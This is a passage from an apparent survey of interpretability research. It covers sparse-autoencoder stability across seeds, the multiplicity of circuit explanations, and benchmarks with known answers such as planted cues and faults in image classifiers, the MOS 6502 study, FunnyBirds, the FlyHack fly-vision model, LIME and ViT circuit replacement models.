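Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured how closely dictionaries from different seeds agree. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine between directions. That average is the stability score, which is 1 for identical dictionaries. Across four runs on DINOv2 that differed only in their seed, TopK autoencoders scored 0.54 and autoencoders with the penalty above scored 0.71.

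An average similarity score doesn't show how many features recur. Fel and colleagues take a score near 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts remain and half are new, but a score of 0.54 could also arise if every feature had a partner about 57 degrees away.

Their remedy restricts the directions an autoencoder can learn. A clustering algorithm, k-means, first sorts the layer's activations into groups and records the centre of each. Every direction must then be a weighted average of these centres, plus a small correction:

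D = WC + Λ

The rows of D are the directions, and the rows of C are the centres, which stay fixed. The weights in each row of W are non-negative and sum to 1, and a preset limit keeps Λ small. This autoencoder had a stability of 0.93 and reconstructed DINOv2's activations almost as well as the TopK version.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that the two runs began with the same dictionary. Both used the same centres, and W initially assigned each direction to one centre, so the directions agreed perfectly before training. Only the autoencoder's other weights and the order of the data varied. In the circle example, two runs that start with directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees may well stay there, although the circle favours no set of directions.

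To test this, they removed the restriction and kept the shared start. The table gives results for DINOv2. A distance of 0 means the two runs learned identical directions.

| Autoencoder | Distance between runs | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Archetypal, restriction removed | 0.068 | 0.570 |
| Ordinary, started from the centres | 0.068 | 0.570 |

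The last two rows describe the same computation in two implementations, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The shared start was enough to make an ordinary autoencoder more stable than the archetypal one. In a language model, Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal autoencoders different starting dictionaries and measured the distance from each direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run. During training, this distance shrank from about 0.88 to 0.35 for archetypal autoencoders, and to 0.17 for ordinary ones.

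They did not repeat that last experiment on a vision network, and their DINOv2 tests used only images of rabbits. So they have shown that the published stability scores are not evidence of convergence, but they have not shown that the restriction is useless for vision. Fel and colleagues also report that archetypal autoencoders were better at recovering separate objects from collages, and this criticism does not affect that result.

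If all activations share a large offset, the cosine will also make directions near them seem alike even when they encode different things. The centres for DINOv2 had an average pairwise cosine of 0.298, which dropped to about zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a step that would have removed this offset, but Brzozowski and Chung could not find it in the public code.

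### Comparing the effects of removal

Two features with exactly the same direction may still be active on different patches, in which case removing one may change the network's output differently from removing the other. Li (2026) tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*.

1. Train five autoencoders on one layer from five seeds, and draw 128 features at random from each.
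2. Pair each feature with its match in each of the other four autoencoders, again using the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. This gives 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs.
3. Ablate the first feature by subtracting its contribution from every vector in the layer. Run the later layers and record the change δ in the network's final output.
4. Restore the layer, ablate the matched feature in the same way on the same images, and record the change δ′. The second autoencoder computes its own coefficients.
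5. Compare the two changes over 500 images that neither autoencoder saw in training:

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

The error ε is 0 if the two ablations have the same effect and 1 if the second has none. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two effects is no more than half the size of the first. A match whose ablation has the same effect at half strength therefore just passes. Li chose this bound before measuring the three settings in the table.

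| Layer | Features in each autoencoder | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Features that pass with all four matches, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

The bound affects these shares but not their order. At DINOv2's layer 6, the share rises from 7.5 per cent with a bound of 0.1 to 16.3 per cent with a bound of 0.5.

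Judging by three controls, chance explains almost none of the agreement. In one, Li left the second autoencoder's directions at their random starting values, and none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. In another, added after seeing the main results, Li kept the same autoencoders but paired each feature with another feature's match, and none of 4,608 pairs passed. The third used autoencoders trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. One pair passed among 2,560 in one setting and none passed in another, and Li did not run this control at DINOv2's layer 6.

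The controls matter because more familiar evaluations can miss the problem. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random start score close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations. Features can therefore score well even when training has done little to find their directions.

The share of pairs that pass seems to depend on both dictionary size and layer. In a preliminary setting that Li used to develop the test, autoencoders with 6,144 features at DINOv2's layer 11 passed 41 per cent of pairs. Halving the dictionary raised this to 70 per cent, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12 per cent. But the layer-6 autoencoders were much less sparse, averaging 552 active features per vector, compared with 76 for the smaller dictionaries at layer 11. A stronger sparsity penalty might change the result for layer 6. All the autoencoders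 learned from only 4,000 photographs, so the percentages may not hold for autoencoders trained on far more images.

### Why similar features can fail

At the layer where the ablation takes place, the error for a pair depends on three quantities:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' coefficients across all patches, and r is the size of the second feature's coefficients relative to the first's. If r is 1 and both c and ρ are 0.9, the layer error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38, which is well above 0.25, so two moderate mismatches can together cause a failure. At DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though the cosines between their directions and between the weights that activate them were both above 0.7.

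This formula predicts the result of the full test well. With a cut-off of 0.25, Li mispredicted 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based only on the features' directions and activating weights. The formula is also about a hundred times faster than the full test at DINOv2's layer 6, because it doesn't require running the later layers for every ablation. Li devised it after the main comparison, but its advantage held on new images and on a second sample of features.

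Later layers can still turn a small difference into a large one. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on images that Li had not used to select the pair. When the effect on the output matters, the layer error is useful as a first screen, but the ablation is still needed.

Two features that pass the test have similar effects, but a researcher may still have named either one incorrectly. Li tried to use labelled objects in the photographs to check whether matched features keep the same name, but more than nine in ten features did not correspond closely enough to any labelled object to be named.

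### Stable subspaces, unstable features

Features that differ between seeds may still come from the same part of the activation space. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average recurrence rate was about 75 per cent.

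They then compared groups of unstable features, meaning those that recurred in at most 5 per cent of runs. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining some directions, such as a plane within three-dimensional space. The subspace that best captured the unstable features from one seed also captured those from other seeds well. Similarly, the four directions in the circle example vary but always lie in the same plane. Individual unstable features also mattered less than stable ones, since removing them harmed reconstruction much less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for how rarely unstable features are active.

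Li ran a related test on vision networks. If a second autoencoder only splits a feature into several, some combination of those should reproduce the effect of removing the original. Li fitted a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second autoencoder's features. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 pairs whose directions or activating weights matched poorly, and at most 11 of them passed the test when this sum was used.

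This is compatible with a shared subspace. In the circle example, the first dictionary's feature at 0 degrees contributes a horizontal vector to a point at 45 degrees. In the second dictionary, only the feature at 45 degrees is active on that point, and rescaling its contribution can't make it horizontal. The two dictionaries describe the same plane, but removing a feature from one has no exact equivalent in the other. A recurring subspace is therefore good evidence that a layer varies in certain ways, but it doesn't justify treating any single direction within it as the network's own unit.

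### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Several circuits may fit the same evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search through the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Researchers first looked for circuits by deleting parts of a network and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

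They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

For each algorithm, the researchers searched for groups of units that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each candidate by using activation patching and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The percentage of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The search found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The algorithms are distinct explanations because they compute different intermediate values. When both inputs are 1, "A or B" is 1 in the first algorithm, but both intermediate values in the second are 0.

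As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so more varied behaviour seems to rule some out.

They also tested a larger network on a task closer to vision, telling handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only a small section at its output end, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the rest of the network contains at least one valid circuit, the whole network must have at least 3,209. This was a simple, fully connected network with a very easy task. An explanation of an ImageNet classifier would have to satisfy many more tests, but the classifier also has vastly more parts from which to build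 candidate explanations. The counts don't show which effect is stronger.

### Matching almost any algorithm

A network can appear to match an algorithm only because the mapping between them is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network if researchers may use any reversible mapping of each layer's activations.

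1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has some set of activations that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, each layer's activations are different for every input, so an unrestricted mapping can identify the input from them and work out what the algorithm would compute. Under the third, some set of activations will always make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The match then reflects computation done by the mapping rather than how the network works.

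Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem by also matching algorithms to networks that could not solve the task. In language models with random weights, flexible mappings reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. Linear mappings approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. The theorem shows that a matching map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

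Méloux and colleagues' counts and this theorem aren't specifically about trained vision networks. Digital images satisfy the theorem's first assumption, since each pixel takes one of a fixed number of values. The second may fail in a CNN, because its ReLUs can erase the difference between two images. Many vision studies also restrict their mappings. For example, the work on ViTs that judge whether two objects are the same looked only for directions that encode shape and colour, so the theorem doesn't make its results meaningless. But the evidence then depends partly on that restriction, so researchers need a reason to think it suits the network.

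### Assumptions that papers leave out

Lin and Liu argue that a paper making a causal claim should list the assumptions the claim requires and test at least one. The claim that a sparse autoencoder's feature causes some behaviour assumes, among other things, that the autoencoder recovers the network's own features and that those features can't be divided further. Steering the network with a feature can show that the feature has an effect, but doesn't test either assumption.

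They support this with an audit whose May 2026 version reports three samples.

| Papers | Who coded them | What they read | Papers with a section on these assumptions | Papers that offered a success measure in place of the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One coder | Main text | 0 | 5, and 3 more in part |
| 30 | Two coders | Abstracts and basic details | 0 | 19 or 26, depending on how disagreements are resolved |
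| 20 of those 30 | One of the authors | Abstracts | 0 | 16 |

The sample of ten provides the best evidence, although Lin and Liu selected the papers deliberately and most are about language models. Six of the ten discussed some assumptions, but not in a dedicated section. The zeros for the larger samples are weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts, which can hardly contain a section on assumptions and wouldn't show whether the paper has one. Agreement between the two coders on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was also low, with a kappa of 0.26. The audit shows that some prominent papers leave important assumptions unstated. It doesn't show how common the omission is, though the case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on that.

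### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it lets people predict and control what a network does. They point to a dispute over whether editing a direction can work by activating a pathway that the network normally leaves dormant. Part of the defence was that the resulting explanation still predicted the network's behaviour and let people change it. Physics also has rival formulations, such as Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, that make the same predictions.

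This reply is convincing for some purposes. Someone who wants to stop OpenCLIP from misreading photographs that contain words needs a circuit whose suppression prevents the errors, and it doesn't matter if another circuit would work just as well.

But control can also depend on which analysis a researcher runs. In Li's three settings, between 30 and 88 per cent of matched pairs failed the test. An engineer who has checked that removing one feature is safe can't assume that removing its match is also safe after retraining the autoencoder. Each new dictionary needs its own check, even if nobody cares which features are "real".

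The reply also helps less with a claim about how a network works, such as the claim that it recognises dogs by their fur, if a circuit without a fur detector predicts the labels just as well. Some disagreements are less serious because the competing descriptions partly agree. The two dictionaries for the circle have features for different sets of four orientations, but both support the claim that the layer encodes orientation in a particular plane.

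## Testing the methods where the answer is known

Two analyses that agree can both be wrong, so repeating an analysis doesn't show that it is accurate. Researchers can instead apply a method to a system whose workings they already know and see whether it recovers them. The system may be a machine people designed or a network with a cue or fault planted during training. It may also be a network small enough for researchers to measure every part, or one with random weights, which has learned nothing.

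### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely. Its transistors form logic gates, the gates form adders and registers, and these carry out instructions one after another. An earlier project had photographed the chip and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it, record every transistor and disable any of them. They studied the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

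Disabling one transistor at a time made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The other 385 transistors each stopped only one or two games. A transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong belongs to something like an adder, which that game happened to need, but someone who knew nothing about processors might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". The ablation shows that the game depends on the transistor, but it would be a mistake to name the transistor's function after the behaviour that failed.

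Recording the transistors was misleading too. The activity of some depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording present is directly involved in setting brightness. They also summarised the activity of all the transistors as six underlying signals. Some followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. Both findings are true, but they fall far short of explaining how the chip carries out an instruction.

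Jonas and Kording compared these results with the textbook account but did not score them. They note that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation instead of starting a whole game. Trained networks are often highly redundant, so ablation is more likely to miss important parts in a network than in the chip, where more than 40 per cent of the transistors are individually indispensable.

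### Planted cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in the images used to train networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. Each cue marked one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, a hospital tag reading "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty. The other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

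A network might ignore a planted cue, so they first measured whether it relied on the cue. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the marked class, then counted how many switched to that class. If more than 85 per cent switched, they considered the network to rely on the cue. If fewer than 10 per cent switched for every cue and class, they considered it normal.

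They then made saliency maps for images containing the tag and compared each with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The table gives the similarity, where 1 means identical. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
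| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For the dog networks, the gradient map was even closer to the ideal when the network ignored the tag. A bright tag on a saliency map is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the tag. Guided backpropagation has the highest score in every column, which fits the earlier finding that its maps hardly change when the weights are random. A method that outlines whatever stands out in an image will mark a tag even if the network ignores it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

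TCAV, another method they tested, measures how a class score changes along a direction that represents a concept the user has chosen. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only when the user tested for them. It also performed poorly on blur.

An engineer usually doesn't know which cue to look for. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the two kinds of network on images without the cue, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. Their figures are less clear than that conclusion. On hand X-rays, the two networks' maps did differ for three of the methods, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak. But two normal networks trained from different seeds might differ as much, and an engineer with only one network would have nothing to compare.

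They also ran a more direct test, in which 200 people saw a dog classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. Among people who had not been warned about planted cues, the median rating for a classifier that relied on such a cue was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, only those who used TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2.

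### Planted faults

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 by training it further on ImageNet with a few altered or relabelled images. Each fault links a trigger to a wrong label.

- Four triggers are small pictures pasted into the image. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the network answer "bullfrog".
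- Four are styles applied to the whole image. Elephant skin produces the label "ice cream".
- Four are objects that happen to be in the photograph. A fork produces the label "cicada".

The pasted pictures and styles worked on 82 to 100 per cent of test images, and the objects on 31 to 43 per cent.

Casper and colleagues first gave 16 saliency methods images containing a pasted trigger. Most of the methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the trigger. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares 15 methods on nine measures, partly because an edge detector can locate objects well without reflecting the network's decision.

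An engineer who doesn't know about a fault will probably have no images that contain its trigger. So Casper and colleagues also tested nine tools that start from the wrong label the fault produces and either synthesise images or search for combinations of image patches. For each fault, people saw ten of a tool's images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The researchers surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and 100 who saw the output of all nine. No single tool let people identify the trigger more than half the time, and none worked in general for the style faults. Combining the tools gave the best average, but its lead was not statistically significant.

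The study also found that images made for the output unit of the wrong class helped people more than images made for the ten inner units that raised that class's score most. Inner units often respond to things unrelated to the fault, so looking at them can distract people.

In some ways, this test is easier than finding a real fault. The correct answer was always among the options, and Casper and colleagues note that planting a fault tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and label. But they also say that failing the test may not be strong evidence against a tool, since 12 faults can't represent everything that goes wrong in a network.

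### Artificial birds with removable parts

With a planted cue, researchers know one thing that a network uses, but not how much it depends on everything else. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured how much networks depend on each part of a computer-drawn bird. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A program can redraw any bird without its beak, for example, and show the background that the beak was hiding. Blacking out pixels can give a network a kind of image it has never seen, but removing a part does not, because the training images included birds with missing parts. The importance of a part is how much the network's score for the bird's species drops when that part is removed.

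To test an explanation, they rank the parts by how much importance it gives them and compute the rank correlation ρ with the measured drops. The result is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

correctness = ½ + ½ × (average of ρ over the test images)

A random ranking would score about 0.5. Other measures test whether the explanation finds all the important parts, leaves out unimportant ones, and changes appropriately when the user asks about a different species.

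Across 24 combinations of network and explanation method, the explanations were generally weak on correctness. They tended to identify the important areas but were unreliable about which mattered more. The ranking of the methods also changed from one architecture to another, so a test on one network doesn't establish which method is best. Integrated gradients did best on average among methods that work with any network. BagNet had the highest overall score. It adds up evidence from small patches, which suits an explanation that assigns a value to each area.

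Hesse and colleagues also examined ProtoPNet, a network whose explanation for a label is a match between a patch of the test image and a similar-looking patch from a training image. Only 510 of 1,000 matches paired patches showing the same body part, and 26.3 per cent of the test patches touched no part of the bird.

The measured importances do not fully capture what a network uses. There are 2,592 combinations of parts and only 50 species, so a few parts may be enough to identify a bird. If a network can recognise a species either by its tail or by its beak and wings, removing the tail may hardly change the network's score. An explanation that correctly marked the tail would then lose points. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their correctness measure assumes each part acts separately, so the low scores may partly reflect that assumption.

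*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extends the approach to silhouettes of the birds, time series and tables of numbers, and reports significant limitations in the nine methods it tested. It defines the right answer as whatever the network depends on, even a cue the network should have ignored, so the test also works for inaccurate networks.

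*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) instead takes the right answer from the images, which show circles, squares and triangles on cluttered backgrounds. Because its networks are about 99 per cent accurate, it assumes that they rely on the shapes. This assumption is reasonable, but a network could recognise a square from one corner. A map that correctly marked only that corner would score badly because the expected answer marks the whole square.

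### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar false findings, and proposes running the full analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If T is the result for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, then

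p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper's experiments use language models. Probes on every layer of BERT separated positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random copies. For grammatical categories, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. The other layers do contain grammatical information, but much of it is already in the representation of each word, and random layers preserve it. The control therefore measures what training added, as the comparisons with untrained networks did for vision probes.

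Passing this control is only a minimum requirement, as the paper shows with a tiny network. The input is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher tests circuits by setting everything outside them to zero, A alone, B alone and the two together all reproduce the output for both inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

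If the researcher also sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B would output 0. The same test on B rules out a circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit with both units. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

### Measuring every connection in a model of fly vision

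Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested circuit methods on flyvis, a model of how fruit flies see motion. Its creators wired 64 cell types according to a map of the fly's visual system, then trained 50 versions to estimate motion in video. All the connections from one cell type to another share a single strength, which gives 604 connection classes. This is few enough to intervene on each class separately and measure the result:

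effect of class j = (M − Mⱼ) / M

Here M is the model's response to a moving pattern, and Mⱼ is its response after the intervention. The known answer for each response is therefore a list of 604 measured effects, not a mechanism someone designed. Dhawan measured two responses in each of ten models.

Attribution patching is a quick way to estimate all these effects from gradients. The usual version estimates what would happen if a connection's strength were zero. Dhawan compared these estimates with the measured effects of a different intervention, which replaced a connection's current with its average on other videos. The rank correlation was 0.126, and it rose to 0.872 when Dhawan changed the estimate to account for the replacement current.

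Setting connections to zero can rank them differently from replacing them with their averages. For example, suppose the response rises by 1 for each unit of current. One connection carries a current of 5 on the test video and averages 4.9 on the other videos, while a second carries 1 and averages 0. Setting them to zero lowers the response by 5 and 1, but replacing them with their averages lowers it by 0.1 and 1, so the order reverses. The usual estimate ranked connections in much the same order as the measured effects of setting them to zero, with a rank correlation of about 0.89.

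The improvement was much smaller for finding the most important connections. The probability that the estimate ranked a true top-20 connection above one outside the top 20 rose only from 0.933 to 0.970. Even the matched estimate placed only about 13 of the true top 20 in its own top 20. The mismatch mainly distorted the estimated effect sizes, including those of the larger effects.

Even perfect knowledge of each connection's individual effect did not produce a compact circuit. Dhawan kept the connections with the largest measured effects and set the rest to zero. Reproducing the model's behaviour on at least six of eight test videos took a median of 320 of the 604 connections.

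Another method appeared to do far better, but the values it inserted supplied information about the video. It replaced the current in each removed connection with that connection's average on the same video. In 16 of 20 cases it found a sufficient circuit, typically with four or five connections. Only 3 of those 16 circuits contained any path from the light receptors to the output.

Dhawan also looked for small sets of cell types that preserve the model's sensitivity to direction. A set succeeded if at least six of eight types of motion-detecting cell kept roughly their preferred direction and at least half their selectivity. The search started from a core of 21 types, added up to 15 more, and succeeded in 25 of the 50 models. One type, Mi1, was in all 25 successful sets, but the other members varied. The criterion is lenient. When Dhawan rechecked six successful sets and required responses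 between half and twice the normal size, only two still passed.

Showing the reverse-phi illusion is not evidence that a model works like a fly's visual system. In this illusion, a moving pattern seems to go backwards because its light and dark parts swap at each step. Flies experience it, and many of the flyvis models showed the same reversal, including 37 of 50 in one condition. But so did all ten small and medium-sized CNNs that Dhawan had trained on the same task without any fly wiring.

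*FlyHack* is one preprint about a small model, and most of its tests use simple moving stripes, so its exact figures may not carry over to an ImageNet classifier. But the mismatch between estimate and intervention could arise in any network, because the two calculate different things.

### From known answers to ordinary networks

If a method gives a false alarm in these tests by marking a tag that the network ignores, a similar mark for an ordinary network can't establish that the network uses what is marked. A miss is less informative, because a method that misses a planted style might still find faults that arise naturally.

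Passing these tests is a reason to trust a method only under similar conditions. The planted cues that methods found were visible and localised, and the networks relied on them heavily. An ordinary classifier may combine many weak cues, and nobody can tell the user which ones to test. Methods that find a visible cue can also fail when the cue is less visible, as the blurred background shows. Larger networks add a further difficulty, since the number of circuits that fit the same evidence grew rapidly with size even among tiny networks.

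Researchers can narrow this gap by measuring effects directly in the network they want to explain and checking their estimates against them. The circuit search in a ViT described earlier covered only about 2,000 connections, so researchers could intervene on each one. In a larger network, they could intervene on a random sample. This would show whether claims about the importance of single parts are accurate for that network. It would not show what the parts represent, just as a complete and correct list of the transistors that Donkey Kong needs does not identify the adders.

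## Idealised and simplified models as explanations

Even a complete list of measured effects, like the one for the fly model, can be too long to understand. Researchers therefore often explain a network through a simpler model. They may fit a surrogate model to the network's outputs and ignore the steps that produce them. They may build a replacement model, which keeps the network's layers but uses simpler steps inside them. Or they may train a toy network to study a single effect, without imitating any particular network.

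All of these models misdescribe the network somewhere. Whether that matters depends on where the errors lie and what the model is for.

### Fitting a linear model to one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a surrogate method that explains one prediction for one image.

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out, and record the network's probability for the class on each copy.
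3. Fit a weighted sum that predicts this probability from which patches are visible. Copies that are closer to the original count for more.
4. Show the user the patches with the largest weights.

In symbols, the third step chooses the weights w that minimise

loss = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z)²

Here z records whether each patch of one copy is visible (1) or grey (0), f(z) is the network's probability, and π(z) shrinks as the copy gets less like the original. A limit on the number of non-zero weights keeps the result readable. In one example, a network labelled an acoustic guitar as "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have.

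A linear fit can be accurate near one point and badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose a network's zebra score depends on the width x of the stripes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

f(x) = 4x(1 − x)

The score peaks at 1 when x is 0.5 and drops to 0 for the thinnest and widest stripes. For a photograph with x = 0.2, the score is 0.64, and the line that matches the curve's height and slope there is

g(x) = 0.64 + 2.4(x − 0.2)

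At x = 0.25, the line gives 0.76 and the true score is 0.75. At x = 0.8, the line gives 2.08, which is above the maximum possible score, and the true score is 0.64. A user who had only the line would conclude that wider stripes always raise the score, and could not tell from the line where this stops being true.

The fit also depends on what the experimenter compares the image with. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, point out that greying out patches makes grey areas seem irrelevant, because greying them changes nothing. If the experimenter compares the image with a blurred copy instead, the network will seem not to use colour, because blurring keeps the colours.

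The explanation also depends on how a method weights the copies. Suppose a network's dog score is 1 if at least one eye is visible and 0 if both are covered. Covering either eye of an intact dog changes nothing, so a method that considers only single changes like these gives each eye a weight of 0. A method that averages over all combinations gives each eye 0.5, because uncovering one eye raises the score by 1 when the other is covered and by 0 when it isn't. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe both kinds of weighting and find no general reason to prefer either.

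Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME helps people notice a bad classifier. They trained one on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same images, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

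This is good evidence that LIME can draw attention to a cue that a network uses. It doesn't show how often LIME highlights a cue that the network ignores, because the study had no second classifier that ignored the snow. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests with hospital tags, that comparison revealed this error in the saliency maps. Snow also suits LIME because it occupies definite patches. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME could not explain a network that labels sepia photographs "retro", since no set of patches contains the sepia tone.

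### Replacing the steps inside a ViT

The residual replacement model comes from the study by Kim and colleagues in which people rated ViT features as easier to interpret than units. It describes the residual stream at each layer as a set of sparse autoencoder features, plus an error term for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Kim and colleagues accepted only autoencoders that left less than 15 per cent of the variance unexplained. They average each feature's activation over all the patches of the image and draw connections only between neighbouring layers. The estimated importance of a connection from feature u to feature d is

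importance = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the class score minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u across many images. If u is 3 above its median, each unit of u adds 0.4 to d, and each unit of d adds 0.5 to m, the importance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.6.

To extract a circuit, they keep the k most important features in the last layer, then work backwards, keeping in each layer the k features with the most important connections to those already chosen. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit consists mainly of "green" features up to layer 5. Features for round shapes appear at layer 6, features for round fruit at layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths at layer 9.

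Kim and colleagues used three measures to check such circuits. Faithfulness compares the score m of the circuit C with that of the full model G and of an empty circuit ∅:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

If the full model scores 10, the empty circuit 2 and the circuit 9, faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5 per cent. Completeness is how much of the score is lost when the circuit's features are set to their median values and the rest of the model is left intact. Causality is the percentage by which the circuit's features in later layers become less active when its features in one layer are removed. The table gives average percentages over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 ImageNet photographs, with the figures for randomly chosen features in brackets.

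| | ViT trained on labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 94.1 (30.2) | 85.1 (27.5) | 82.3 (27.0) |
| Completeness (share of the score lost) | 99.6 (78.1) | 99.8 (90.1) | 99.7 (84.4) |
| Causality | 54.5 (35.6) | 54.8 (33.9) | 53.8 (31.1) |

The faithfulness figures are impressive compared with the random baseline. Features also clearly outperform units, whose best circuits reached only 61.4 per cent for the first ViT. Completeness is much less informative, because removing random features also eliminates most of the score. The causality figures suggest that the circuits leave out a good deal. When Kim and colleagues removed the chosen features from one layer, those in later layers kept nearly half their activity on average, so something outside the circuits' connections must have been helping to activate them.

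Kim and colleagues also cap faithfulness at 100 per cent, so a circuit that scores higher than the full network, as some pruned CNN circuits do, would get a perfect score even though it behaves differently from it.

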